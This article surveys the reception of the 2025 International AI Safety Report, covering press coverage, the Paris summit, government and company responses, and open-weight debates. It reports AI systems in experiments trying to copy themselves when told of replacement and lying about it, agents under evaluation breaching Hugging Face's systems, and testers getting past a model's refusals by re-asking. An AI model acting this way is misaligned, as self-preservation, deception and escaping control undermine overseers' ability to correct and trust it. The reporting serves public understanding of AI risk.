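# Reception and influence of the first International AI Safety Report (2025)

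## What the report said and how the press covered it

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific literature on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It covers what these systems can do, the risks they carry and techniques for managing those risks. The British government published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France and India co-chaired. It was the first full edition, following an interim report published in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. Two short Key Updates came out in October and November 2025, and a second edition in February 2026.

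### Mandate and authorship

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the summit's term for the most advanced models, and Britain commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The UK government's announcement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), limited Bengio's team to summarising existing research and barred it from making policy or regulatory recommendations. This kind of work, called evidence synthesis, does not require the experts to agree, and the contributors to the 2025 report wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

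The report lists 96 contributors. Bengio worked with a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and a lead writer, Daniel Privitera. Another 28 people made up the writing group, and 32 more, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, served as senior advisers. The remaining 33, about a third of the total, formed the Expert Advisory Panel. Thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member.

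Some of the launch publicity wrongly described all the report's contributors as nominees. The UK government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, described 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries". Bengio's own institute, Mila, made the same mistake in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), which said that countries and international organisations had nominated all 96 contributors. Rounding 96 up to 100 does no harm, and most newspapers did it too. Treating every contributor as a national nominee is more misleading, because it makes the writers look like delegates when Bengio picked the writing group himself.

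Bengio and the British government both named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments, as a model for the report. Bengio did so in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his site, and the government did so when it released the project's guiding principles in February 2024. In both the IPCC's work and the AI report, scientists assess published research for governments and leave the policy to them. But government delegations approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while the rules for the AI report, which the UK government published as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the Chair the final say on content and wording.

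### The main findings

The International AI Safety Report sorted the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers fake content for fraud or sexual abuse, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks arise from wide deployment and include effects on jobs, a research gap between rich and poor countries, dependence on a few companies, and harm to the environment, privacy and copyright.

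The evidence for these risks was uneven, and the report was fairly clear about where. It treated scams, non-consensual intimate images and biased outputs as established harms, but described the evidence for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "gradually emerging". On biological weapons, it cited evidence in both directions. In new experiments, an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than human experts with internet access did, and one company had raised its biological risk rating for its best model from low to medium. But building a weapon still took substantial resources and expertise, and much of the relevant research is classified.

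A separate section covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It reports broad agreement on judging these models by marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to that already posed by closed models and other existing tools.

The best-known idea in the 2025 report is the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes advance suddenly, and risks can grow just as suddenly. For example, cheating on schoolwork with AI went from negligible to widespread within a year. Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may be too late to prepare. The report did not favor either course, but pointed to early warning systems and risk management frameworks that might ease the dilemma. Some trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, while others require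 developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

The report defined loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities for this, but they differed greatly about the next several years. Some considered the scenario implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought its severity warranted attention. The consensus on capabilities has become dated faster than the disagreement about the future. In September 2026, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body that Bengio co-chairs, examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached Hugging Face's systems. It found the main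 conditions for loss of control present together in a real system, though it did not predict a severe case.

### What the launch stories kept and dropped

The Associated Press's launch-day story, *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025), opens with job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok". Further down, it conveys much of the report's uncertainty. It notes that AI's instructions for making weapons might not capture the practical difficulties, and that researchers disagreed about jobs. It also quotes Bengio on the experts' differences over timing and scenarios, and says that the report avoided ranking the risks or recommending policies. The story describes how AI could run out of control, but leaves out that experts thought current systems incapable of it and that some found the whole scenario implausible.

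*AI could pose new risks such as job losses* (2025), published by Euronews, is a shortened version of AP's story. It replaces "running amok" with the more sober "society losing control over the technology" and keeps the caveats about weapons and jobs, but cuts Bengio's remarks on disagreement and the paragraph about policy recommendations. It preserves some of the report's neutrality by keeping a line about each country choosing its own response, but Euronews readers had little way of knowing that the contributors disagreed among themselves.

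The British trade magazine Computer Weekly opened *First international AI safety report published* with the coming diplomacy in Paris and the uncertainty surrounding many of the threats. It covered systemic risks before the others, with long passages on inequality, market concentration and the low-paid workers who label training data, and it quoted the full range of opinion on loss of control. The Guardian's Dan Milmo also quoted that range in *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (2025), after covering jobs and the environment. Neither story reported the consensus that existing systems could not escape control, but Milmo included a similar point from Bengio, who told him that AI agents could not yet plan far enough ahead to do so.

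In Canada, Mark Lowey's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (2025) opens with agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act with little human oversight, and then reproduces the report's key findings almost in full. It is the most complete of the stories, but it mistakenly includes among those findings a sentence about Donald Trump rolling back AI safety rules, as an example of competitive pressure on governments. The example must be Lowey's own, because work on the report ended on 5 December 2024, more than six weeks before Trump took office.

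These are only a handful of stories, but their differences seem to follow from their format. The two that quoted the range of opinion on loss of control both went through the risks one at a time. The wire copy had to reduce the whole report to a few sentences about danger, so the range of expert opinion was easy to leave out.

### What "backed by 30 countries" meant

AP also reported that 30 countries, "including the U.S. and China", backed the report, and called this rare cooperation between the two rivals. The British press release used a stronger word, "mandated". The basis for these claims is that both countries agreed at Bletchley Park, along with others, to support the report's development, and each then nominated a panel member: Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

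A government could support the report or nominate a panel member without endorsing the text. In the UK government's list of panel members (2024), the nominees' role was to advise the Chair and promote the findings in their home countries. Under the UK government's rules, the panel would meet at least twice and comment on drafts. Bengio, the Chair, was to seek consensus and decide where he could not get it, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules include no step for governments to approve or sign the report, and according to its disclaimer, the 2025 report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. France and the UK went a little further than the other governments when Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, signed a joint foreword welcoming the work.

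In an interview with Silicon Republic, *'The stakes are high'* (2025), the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit between Ireland's AI experts and the writing team. The Irish side objected that early drafts neglected the effects of AI on human rights, and the team addressed this in later versions. Nominees clearly had some influence over the content, though no government had a veto. That influence is hard to reconcile with the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which says that neither industry nor governments had any.

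American backing was also less secure than AP's phrase "backed by the U.S." suggests, because it came from the previous administration. The Biden administration had nominated Khan, and the drafting ended while Biden was still in office. Trump took office nine days before publication and, as AP reported, rescinded Biden's AI safety policies on his first day. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), states more explicitly that the panel gave "technical feedback only", and its list of participating countries no longer includes the United States.

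### The AFP story: Bengio's views under the report's name

On 6 February 2025, as scientists gathered in Paris ahead of the summit, Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure. The French news agency AFP covered the talk in *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025), and newspapers in several countries picked up the story. The article is mostly about Bengio, although its headline is about the report.

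The version that Free Malaysia Today ran under the same headline reported Bengio's fear that people could lose control of AI systems, which might act from "their own will to survive". He called for heavier international regulation and for more safety research, which received only "a tiny fraction" of the investment in AI. He told the audience that his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years. AFP correctly attributed each of these statements to him, but the story leaves out the experts who considered loss of control implausible and doesn't mention that the report takes no position on policy. A reader who saw only the headline would reasonably take Bengio's fears for the findings of around 100 experts.

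Free Malaysia Today stated that impression outright in a picture caption, writing that the International AI Safety Report "pushed for tighter regulations" and for more safety research. The text directly beneath attributes both calls to Bengio. Hürriyet Daily News carried the story without this caption, and the Kenyan copy under AFP's byline has a different one, so an editor in Malaysia probably wrote it.

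The caption is wrong about regulation. The 2025 report states that it does not comment on which policies might be appropriate and is not "in any way prescriptive". It comes closest to calling for rules when it notes that regulators can require certain techniques for reducing risk, but this only describes an option, and the report warns that all the techniques have limits. The caption's claim about research has more support. The report lists questions on which researchers broadly agreed that progress would help, such as how general-purpose models work internally, but it was Bengio, in the talk, who complained about the share of investment.

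Bengio had separated his role as the report's Chair from his advocacy when he spoke to AP the week before, explaining that the report did not aim to propose any particular way of evaluating AI systems. In Paris he presented the report and argued for regulation from the same stage. He was entitled to do both, and the report's disclaimer separates it from the views of its Chair and of governments. Still, it is hard to blame the press for all of the confusion.

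### Events that overtook the text

Part of the report was already out of date when it appeared. After the writing period ended on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note about them at the front. He wrote that the results were significantly stronger than those of any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and that o3 outperformed many human experts on some of these tests. He described one result as a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently.

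He wrote that the o3 results suggested progress might stay fast or even accelerate, largely through inference scaling, which means letting a trained model use more computation on each problem. He asked readers to remember, when reading every risk assessment in the document, that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote it. He added that there was not yet any public information about how o3 performed on real-world tasks, and no evidence to confirm or rule out major new risks. The writers therefore faced the evidence dilemma themselves.

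TechRepublic's article *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* gave Bengio's note on o3 and the evidence dilemma more prominence than most coverage did, and it kept the caveat about real-world tasks. But it wrongly said that the experts had assessed o3 as part of the report. They had already finished writing, and Bengio's note relayed OpenAI's own figures.

On 20 January, nine days before the report was published, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher* (2025), in The Spectator Australia, described R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1 and far cheaper to create. Bengio still had time to mention R1 in his note, as a sign that researchers were bringing down the cost of inference scaling. The press was more interested in the rivalry between the United States and China. AP mentioned DeepSeek in its second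 paragraph, beside the line about American and Chinese cooperation.

At the École normale supérieure, Bengio warned that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". This opinion is closer to the report than his call for regulation is. The report said, in a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, that competition between companies or countries can lead them to accept larger risks to stay ahead. But the experts finished it before DeepSeek's R1 model existed, so the judgement that R1 had made the race worse was Bengio's own.

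## How governments, AI companies and safety researchers treated the report in Paris

The British government wanted the report to shape the Paris summit, and said in the title of its launch press release that the report would "inform discussions" there. In the same release, Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called safety "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption" and asked for the work to continue in the long term. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, sent a copy of the report to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. In his covering letter, Kyle (2025) called it "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety". He was vaguer about its role in Paris, writing that the interim report had come out "for discussion at" the Seoul summit and the full report "in advance of" the Paris one.

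### Side events and a "back room"

The main summit took place in the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February, after four days of scientific and cultural events. Bengio presented the report at least twice that week, at the École normale supérieure on 6 February and at a side conference on AI testing on 11 February. A French think tank organised the conference in partnership with Microsoft and two other organisations.

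According to *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), by the think tank Renaissance Numérique, Bengio reminded the audience that the report made no recommendations. He then added his own views, as he had in his earlier talk. He described experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself, and lied about having done so. He also argued that companies were investing too little in safety and that they lacked an incentive, such as liability or legal threats.

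The UK government page for the report describes its treatment in Paris in one line, which says it "was presented at the AI Action Summit". This is accurate if the summit is taken to include its side events. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room", while participants hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city. The forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit had pushed the report into "one of many side events and ignored it completely". *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, mentions both the back room and the side event.

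None of these three identifies the session, so the back room may not be the room where Renaissance Numérique's audience heard Bengio. All three were also angry with the summit. But Ali Knott (2025) agreed with them on the main point in *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a slide deck for a university audience in New Zealand. He wrote that the report was meant to inform the discussion in Paris, but "that didn't happen!"

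The report received some support in Paris, so "ignored it completely" goes too far. On the panel after Bengio's second presentation, Denise Wong of Singapore's AI Safety Institute called it a first step towards a global consensus on AI safety, and the OECD planned to contribute to future editions. The panellists also agreed that the most pressing problem in AI safety was the lack of scientific consensus about the risks. This matches the report's own account of how much its contributors disagreed, although it sounds like a criticism right after a presentation of the largest attempt so far to set out the science.

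A summit write-up on the website of AI for Good, a UN programme, gives another explanation for the cool reception: the report was long and "somewhat out of kilter" with the summit's more pragmatic approach to safety, which "looked to tools not rules". This contrast is weak, because the report proposed no rules and spent much of its length on technical tools for reducing risk. But someone who had mainly heard Bengio speak might well have thought the contrast was fair.

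### What the Paris statement said

Fifty-eight countries, including France, India and China, signed the final statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report.

The statement covers safety in a short paragraph near the end. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The signatories reaffirmed a commitment to set up an independent scientific panel on AI at the UN, but they did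 not endorse the International AI Safety Report, which had already been published.

The omission is odder because the report had covered jobs, energy use, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries, which are all among the statement's priorities. The statement could have cited the report on these subjects without mentioning catastrophe.

Governments had settled the summit statement's wording on safety before their leaders met. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that EU member states received on 7 February, has the same safety paragraph as the final statement, word for word, and doesn't mention the report either. The newsletter Transformer had leaked a draft before the summit, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell told it that the draft's failure to address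 catastrophic risks was "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The British government explained the same day why it had refused to sign the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Ministers kept to this explanation. In a parliamentary answer in March, *Artificial Intelligence*, Feryal Clark (2025) said that Britain had worked hard on the wording and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and the workforce. Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word in a letter to another peer in July.

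Some people doubted the British government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* that he suspected the government wanted to align with Washington. Alex Norris, a British minister, denied this on television, according to eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Stanford HAI noted that within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute hosted the report's secretariat. The new name fits the government's stated concern with national security, but it would also have pleased Washington.

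Britain's complaint overlapped with that of the safety researchers, who said the statement avoided the hard questions. But neither the spokesperson nor the two ministers objected that the statement left out the report, which Britain had commissioned and was still paying people to run.

The American reasons are harder to establish because the United States declined to give any, the Law Gazette reported. In his RUSI commentary, Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned widespread speculation that the language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the problem. He also cited a story in The Times that the US had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final statement refers to the UN General Assembly and has a passage on AI and energy, but it leaves out existential risk. The draft of 7 February left it out too, so the omission alone doesn't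 show that American pressure was responsible.

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's general attitude in his speech on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying that his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which an earlier summit had been named after. The line critics quoted most was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

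Vance did not mention the report in his speech and said little that responded to it. He mainly criticized regulation, on which the report took no position. He promised to protect American AI from theft and misuse, and to stop hostile states from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Near the end, he said his argument did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

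### The organisers' case

The French organisers wanted a wider summit than Bletchley, which had brought together about 30 countries to discuss the most advanced models. Paris drew participants from more than 100 countries and also covered access to AI, jobs, energy and culture. The News, a Pakistani paper, quoted Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, as saying, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks." She also pointed to a "very real opportunity aspect". The French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* highlighted another of her remarks, that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" while helping AI develop towards good outcomes.

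The wider agenda produced some concrete initiatives. The statement announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. Wildeford, who disliked the statement, praised Current AI, a new foundation with $400 million in initial funding to help lower-income countries. *'Engine of inequality'* (Dan Milmo, 2025) reported that Bouverot called AI's current environmental trajectory unsustainable in her opening speech, a different kind of risk from the one the safety researchers had in mind.

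Accounts differ on what she said about catastrophic risk in that speech. Transformer reported that she dismissed existential risks as "science fiction", and Ó hÉigeartaigh heard much the same in the opening address. *AI Action Summit*, a daily bulletin from the British trade body techUK, gives a milder version, in which she spoke of the need to move from science fiction to real-world applications and cited Marie Curie on understanding things rather than fearing them. Both versions could easily describe the same passage. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, of the French safety group SaferAI, provide some support for the harsher version in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025). They saw banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They also wrote that the summit played down "exaggerated anxieties" about AI, but did not say whom they were quoting.

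Macron spoke mostly about investment. He announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France and promoted the country's electricity supply with "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's slogan about oil drilling. But he did not share Vance's view of regulation. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to eWeek, which cited the BBC.

The report only partly supports the organisers. Its experts' views on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, so "science fiction" isn't a fair summary of them.

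Outside the government, Tasioulas welcomed the shift from the existential threats that had dominated Bletchley to human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Others who cared about those subjects were disappointed. In the Euronews article *'Devoid of any meaning'*, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Pascale Davies that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, the think tank that had hosted Bengio, found words like "inclusive" and "sustainable" empty without a shared understanding of their meaning, though she liked the energy observatory.

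### What the safety researchers wanted instead

Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* quoted Bengio writing on X that science shows AI "poses major risks in a time horizon" that requires leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit "missed this opportunity". This was his own view. The report found that experts disagreed about the time horizon, as he had told Renaissance Numérique's audience the same week, and it did not advise leaders on how seriously to take the risks.

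Most of the other safety researchers were angry about the summit and said little about the report's contents. The main exception was Wildeford, who called the report "well done", summarised its findings on the uncertain pace of progress and emerging security risks, and predicted that France would regret dismissing it. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, the Bletchley process had used the report to put the study of AI risk on a more rigorous footing. Campos and Touzet described it as a summary of the "scientific consensus" on AI risks, though the report claimed less agreement than that. All three pieces cite the report's treatment in Paris mainly as evidence that France had abandoned what Britain started.

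Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, focused on the statement. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that his institute urged countries not to sign it. Afterwards he told Davies that the text's weakness "led countries not to sign". This agrees with the British explanation, but nothing Vance said suggests that the United States wanted a stronger text on safety.

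These critics disagreed about what to do next. Tegmark wanted the next summit, due in India, to "reset the conversation". In their RUSI commentary, Campos and Touzet preferred to split future summits into two tracks, one on governing the most advanced models and one on using AI in the public interest. If that failed, they suggested a new forum modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference, where governments shared civilian nuclear technology at the height of the Cold War, which led them to start discussing its dangers.

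Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to try to bring Bletchley's goals back into the Indian summit. In his view, combining extreme risks with growth and inclusion would set the camps against each other and weaken the results for all of them. He wanted a separate process for security, limited to the most advanced models and run in close cooperation with technical experts. He expected the Trump administration to find this easier to accept because it would not require broad regulation across society. Countries on good terms with both the West and China, such as Singapore, could help bring the two sides together.

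His plan gives more weight to American politics than the two-track summit does, but only part of the report would be useful to a narrow security forum.

Wildeford was more confident that opinion about AI would shift with time. He argued that it had changed every year since 2022 and expected it to look quite different again in 2026. He still wanted governments to have evaluations, danger thresholds and response plans ready, and worried that opinion would turn too late. He was also the least hostile of the group to the rest of the summit. He agreed with much of Vance's speech, welcomed French investment in AI, and was glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign.

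### How the companies responded

Anthropic came closest to using the report in public. After the summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on the company's website that "nearly 100 leading global experts" had published a scientific report beforehand. He did not give its title, but he almost certainly meant the International AI Safety Report. He cited it on the potential of general-purpose AI to contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but did not mention that the experts disagreed about loss of control.

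Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said the next one should address security risks, economic disruption and how to keep democracies ahead in AI. He asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. He predicted that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. The report supports his general concern about misuse, but the policy requests and timeline are his own. Vance had told governments to be suspicious of such requests from large AI companies. Wildeford replied to Vance that big technology firms mostly lobby against regulation.

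Microsoft helped organize the event where Bengio presented the report, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, spoke on the panel. According to Renaissance Numérique's published summary, she called for an international scientific consensus and named the IPCC as one model for it. She also said she could count the well-established companies doing independent AI testing on one or two hands. Both points are close to the report's concerns, but the summary includes no comment from her on the report itself.

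On 7 February, nine days after the report came out, OpenAI (2025) published a post about the summit that did not mention the report. The post is mainly about economic growth, and then explains at length how the company was keeping the safety commitments it had made at Bletchley and Seoul. In Paris, Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Axios that the summit had a "very different energy" from the earlier ones. OpenAI executives also said that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built than in discussing safety. OpenAI had its own interest in data centres, but if the executives were right, a better slot in the programme might not have led many more leaders to read the report.

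The summit coverage cited here includes no response to the report from Google DeepMind, Meta or Mistral, though they may have commented elsewhere. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral urged Europe and the world to adopt AI faster, but neither remark referred to the report. Joelle Pineau of Meta joined a panel on datasets for scientific research, according to techUK. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework before Paris, and Wildeford complained that it had not done so and that nobody seemed to care.

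Some companies had commented on the report before it came out. The UK government, which doesn't name them, says that "industry leaders" gave valuable input during the review and that Bengio and the writers took up feedback "where needed".

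## Objections to its handling of risk, evidence and open-weight models

The companies named in the 2025 report as reviewers of its drafts include Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leading models are closed, and Meta, Hugging Face and the Chinese developer Zhipu, which release or host models that anyone can download. These companies had competing commercial interests in what the report said about open-weight models. Bengio faced a critic on this subject on stage in Paris.

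### What the report says about open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that turn an input into an output, and training sets their values. The 2025 report describes seven degrees of access, starting with models that only the developer can use, such as Google's Flamingo. Outsiders can use Midjourney through an app, build Claude 3.5 Sonnet into their own software, and fine-tune GPT-4o, which means training it further on their own data. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as Llama 3. BLOOM's developers also released its data and code, under a licence that restricts some uses, and GPT-NeoX came without such restrictions. "Open source" is stricter than "open-weight" because it requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Experts still disagree about whether the training data must be public too.

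The report acknowledges that openness has substantial benefits. The computing power to train Google's Gemini cost an estimated $191 million, which few universities, small companies or governments could afford. Open weights let these organisations adapt a model that someone else paid to train, for example to a minority language. Outside researchers can also examine the model more deeply than they could through an app, and find flaws that its developer missed.

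The same access helps people who want to do harm. They can remove a model's safeguards or fine-tune it for a harmful purpose on their own machines, where the developer cannot see them. Ordinary flaws also spread, because the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. No one can recall a released model. A hosting site can take it down, which deters casual users, but other copies survive, and even Llama-3.1-405B, one of the most capable open models of the time, fits on a USB stick.

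The report assesses open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing technology. In early studies of chatbots from 2023, people with AI and the internet found information about biological weapons about as often as people with only the internet. But several studies found that the release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a large increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The report warns that if regulators compare each release only with what is already available, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one, so regulators first need a fixed limit on the risk they will tolerate. It also notes that most current research doesn't measure the marginal risk of open models.

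### Fu Ying's case for open source

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and ambassador to London who now works at Tsinghua University, shared a panel with Bengio at a Tony Blair Institute event held alongside the summit. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. She argued that open source was the most effective way to keep AI from causing harm, because more people could find and fix problems. Bengio replied that open source also made the technology available to criminals, but he conceded that it was easier to spot safety problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

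The exchange sounds friendlier in *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies centre. In this account, Fu Ying said that the report had received much attention in China. She called one line particularly thought-provoking: the statement that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes. She also acknowledged that open source has risks. The centre had reason to make its own speaker sound diplomatic, and the BBC had reason to emphasise conflict because its headline described a clash, but the two accounts agree on what each speaker argued about open source. Tsinghua CISS dates the panel to 10 February, while the BBC places it before the summit opened that day. The British industry body OpenUK gives 9 February, which is probably right.

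The 2025 report contains both Fu Ying's point about scrutiny and Bengio's about misuse, but it doesn't support her claim that openness is the most effective safeguard. The BBC explained open source as meaning that "everyone can see how they work", which is true of ordinary software but much less true of AI. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a detailed technical paper, but no training code. Even publishing everything would not fully show how a model works, because developers themselves, according to the report, understand little about how their models work inside. Open weights let outsiders test a model thoroughly, but don't let them read it as they would read a program.

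### "Tools not rules"

OpenUK, which represents the open technology sector, objected to the report as a whole. Its *AI Action Summit / Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA AI Openness Report* called the safety report "out of kilter" with the summit, a verdict that also appeared on the AI for Good website. In the introduction, OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, called the safety report "out of step" with the open source solutions on show in Paris. One of these was ROOST, a project with an initial $30 million to build free safety software for online services, which launched with the slogan "tools not rules".

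The section on open models most clearly contradicts the charge that the report preferred rules. It warns policymakers that some rules would not work. It says governments cannot enforce a watermarking requirement on open language models, because users can remove the watermark, and cannot stop people from fine-tuning weights they have already downloaded. OpenUK grants that the report "acknowledges the importance of open source", and its summary of the section is mostly fair.

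OpenUK's objection is stronger if its complaint is that the report was pessimistic about tools. The report described techniques for making open models resist tampering as nascent and said they greatly reduce performance. ROOST doesn't solve this problem, because its software helps online services catch harmful material but does nothing about a person running a modified model at home.

Later evidence mostly supports this pessimism. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research on "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Other researchers reversed it by fine-tuning the model on fewer than 100 examples. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seemed to hold up better. The update also describes modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

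### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap between closed and open-weight models matters because defenders get some warning when a capability appears first in closed models, whose developers can monitor users, ban them and repair safeguards. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, anyone can use that capability without those controls. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year and shrinking.

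More recent estimates put open models months behind closed ones. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general index of capabilities. Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private. Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily, since Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

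The evidence that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing is clearer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In the network attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

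In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee, reported a longer lag for GLM-5.3, a newer model. It used a different index, so the longer lag doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

A short lag between closed and open-weight models supports both sides of the argument in Paris. The researchers in Fu Ying's argument can now inspect models close to the best available, but defenders have only a few months to prepare. The lag also complicates the marginal-risk test. An open model three months behind the closed ones adds little to what AI can do, but it may help criminals considerably because the closed models have safeguards.

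### Whether waiting for evidence is neutral

The idea of marginal risk has also been used as a reason to delay new AI rules. In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understood AI's marginal risks. Because so little research has measured those risks, his condition could postpone new rules for a long time.

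*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado as one voice in a broad coalition. Another is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policy. *Pitfalls* is about this coalition, not the International AI Safety Report. Casper helped to write the report and seven of *A Path*'s 17 authors also contributed to it, so its experts were on both sides of the dispute.

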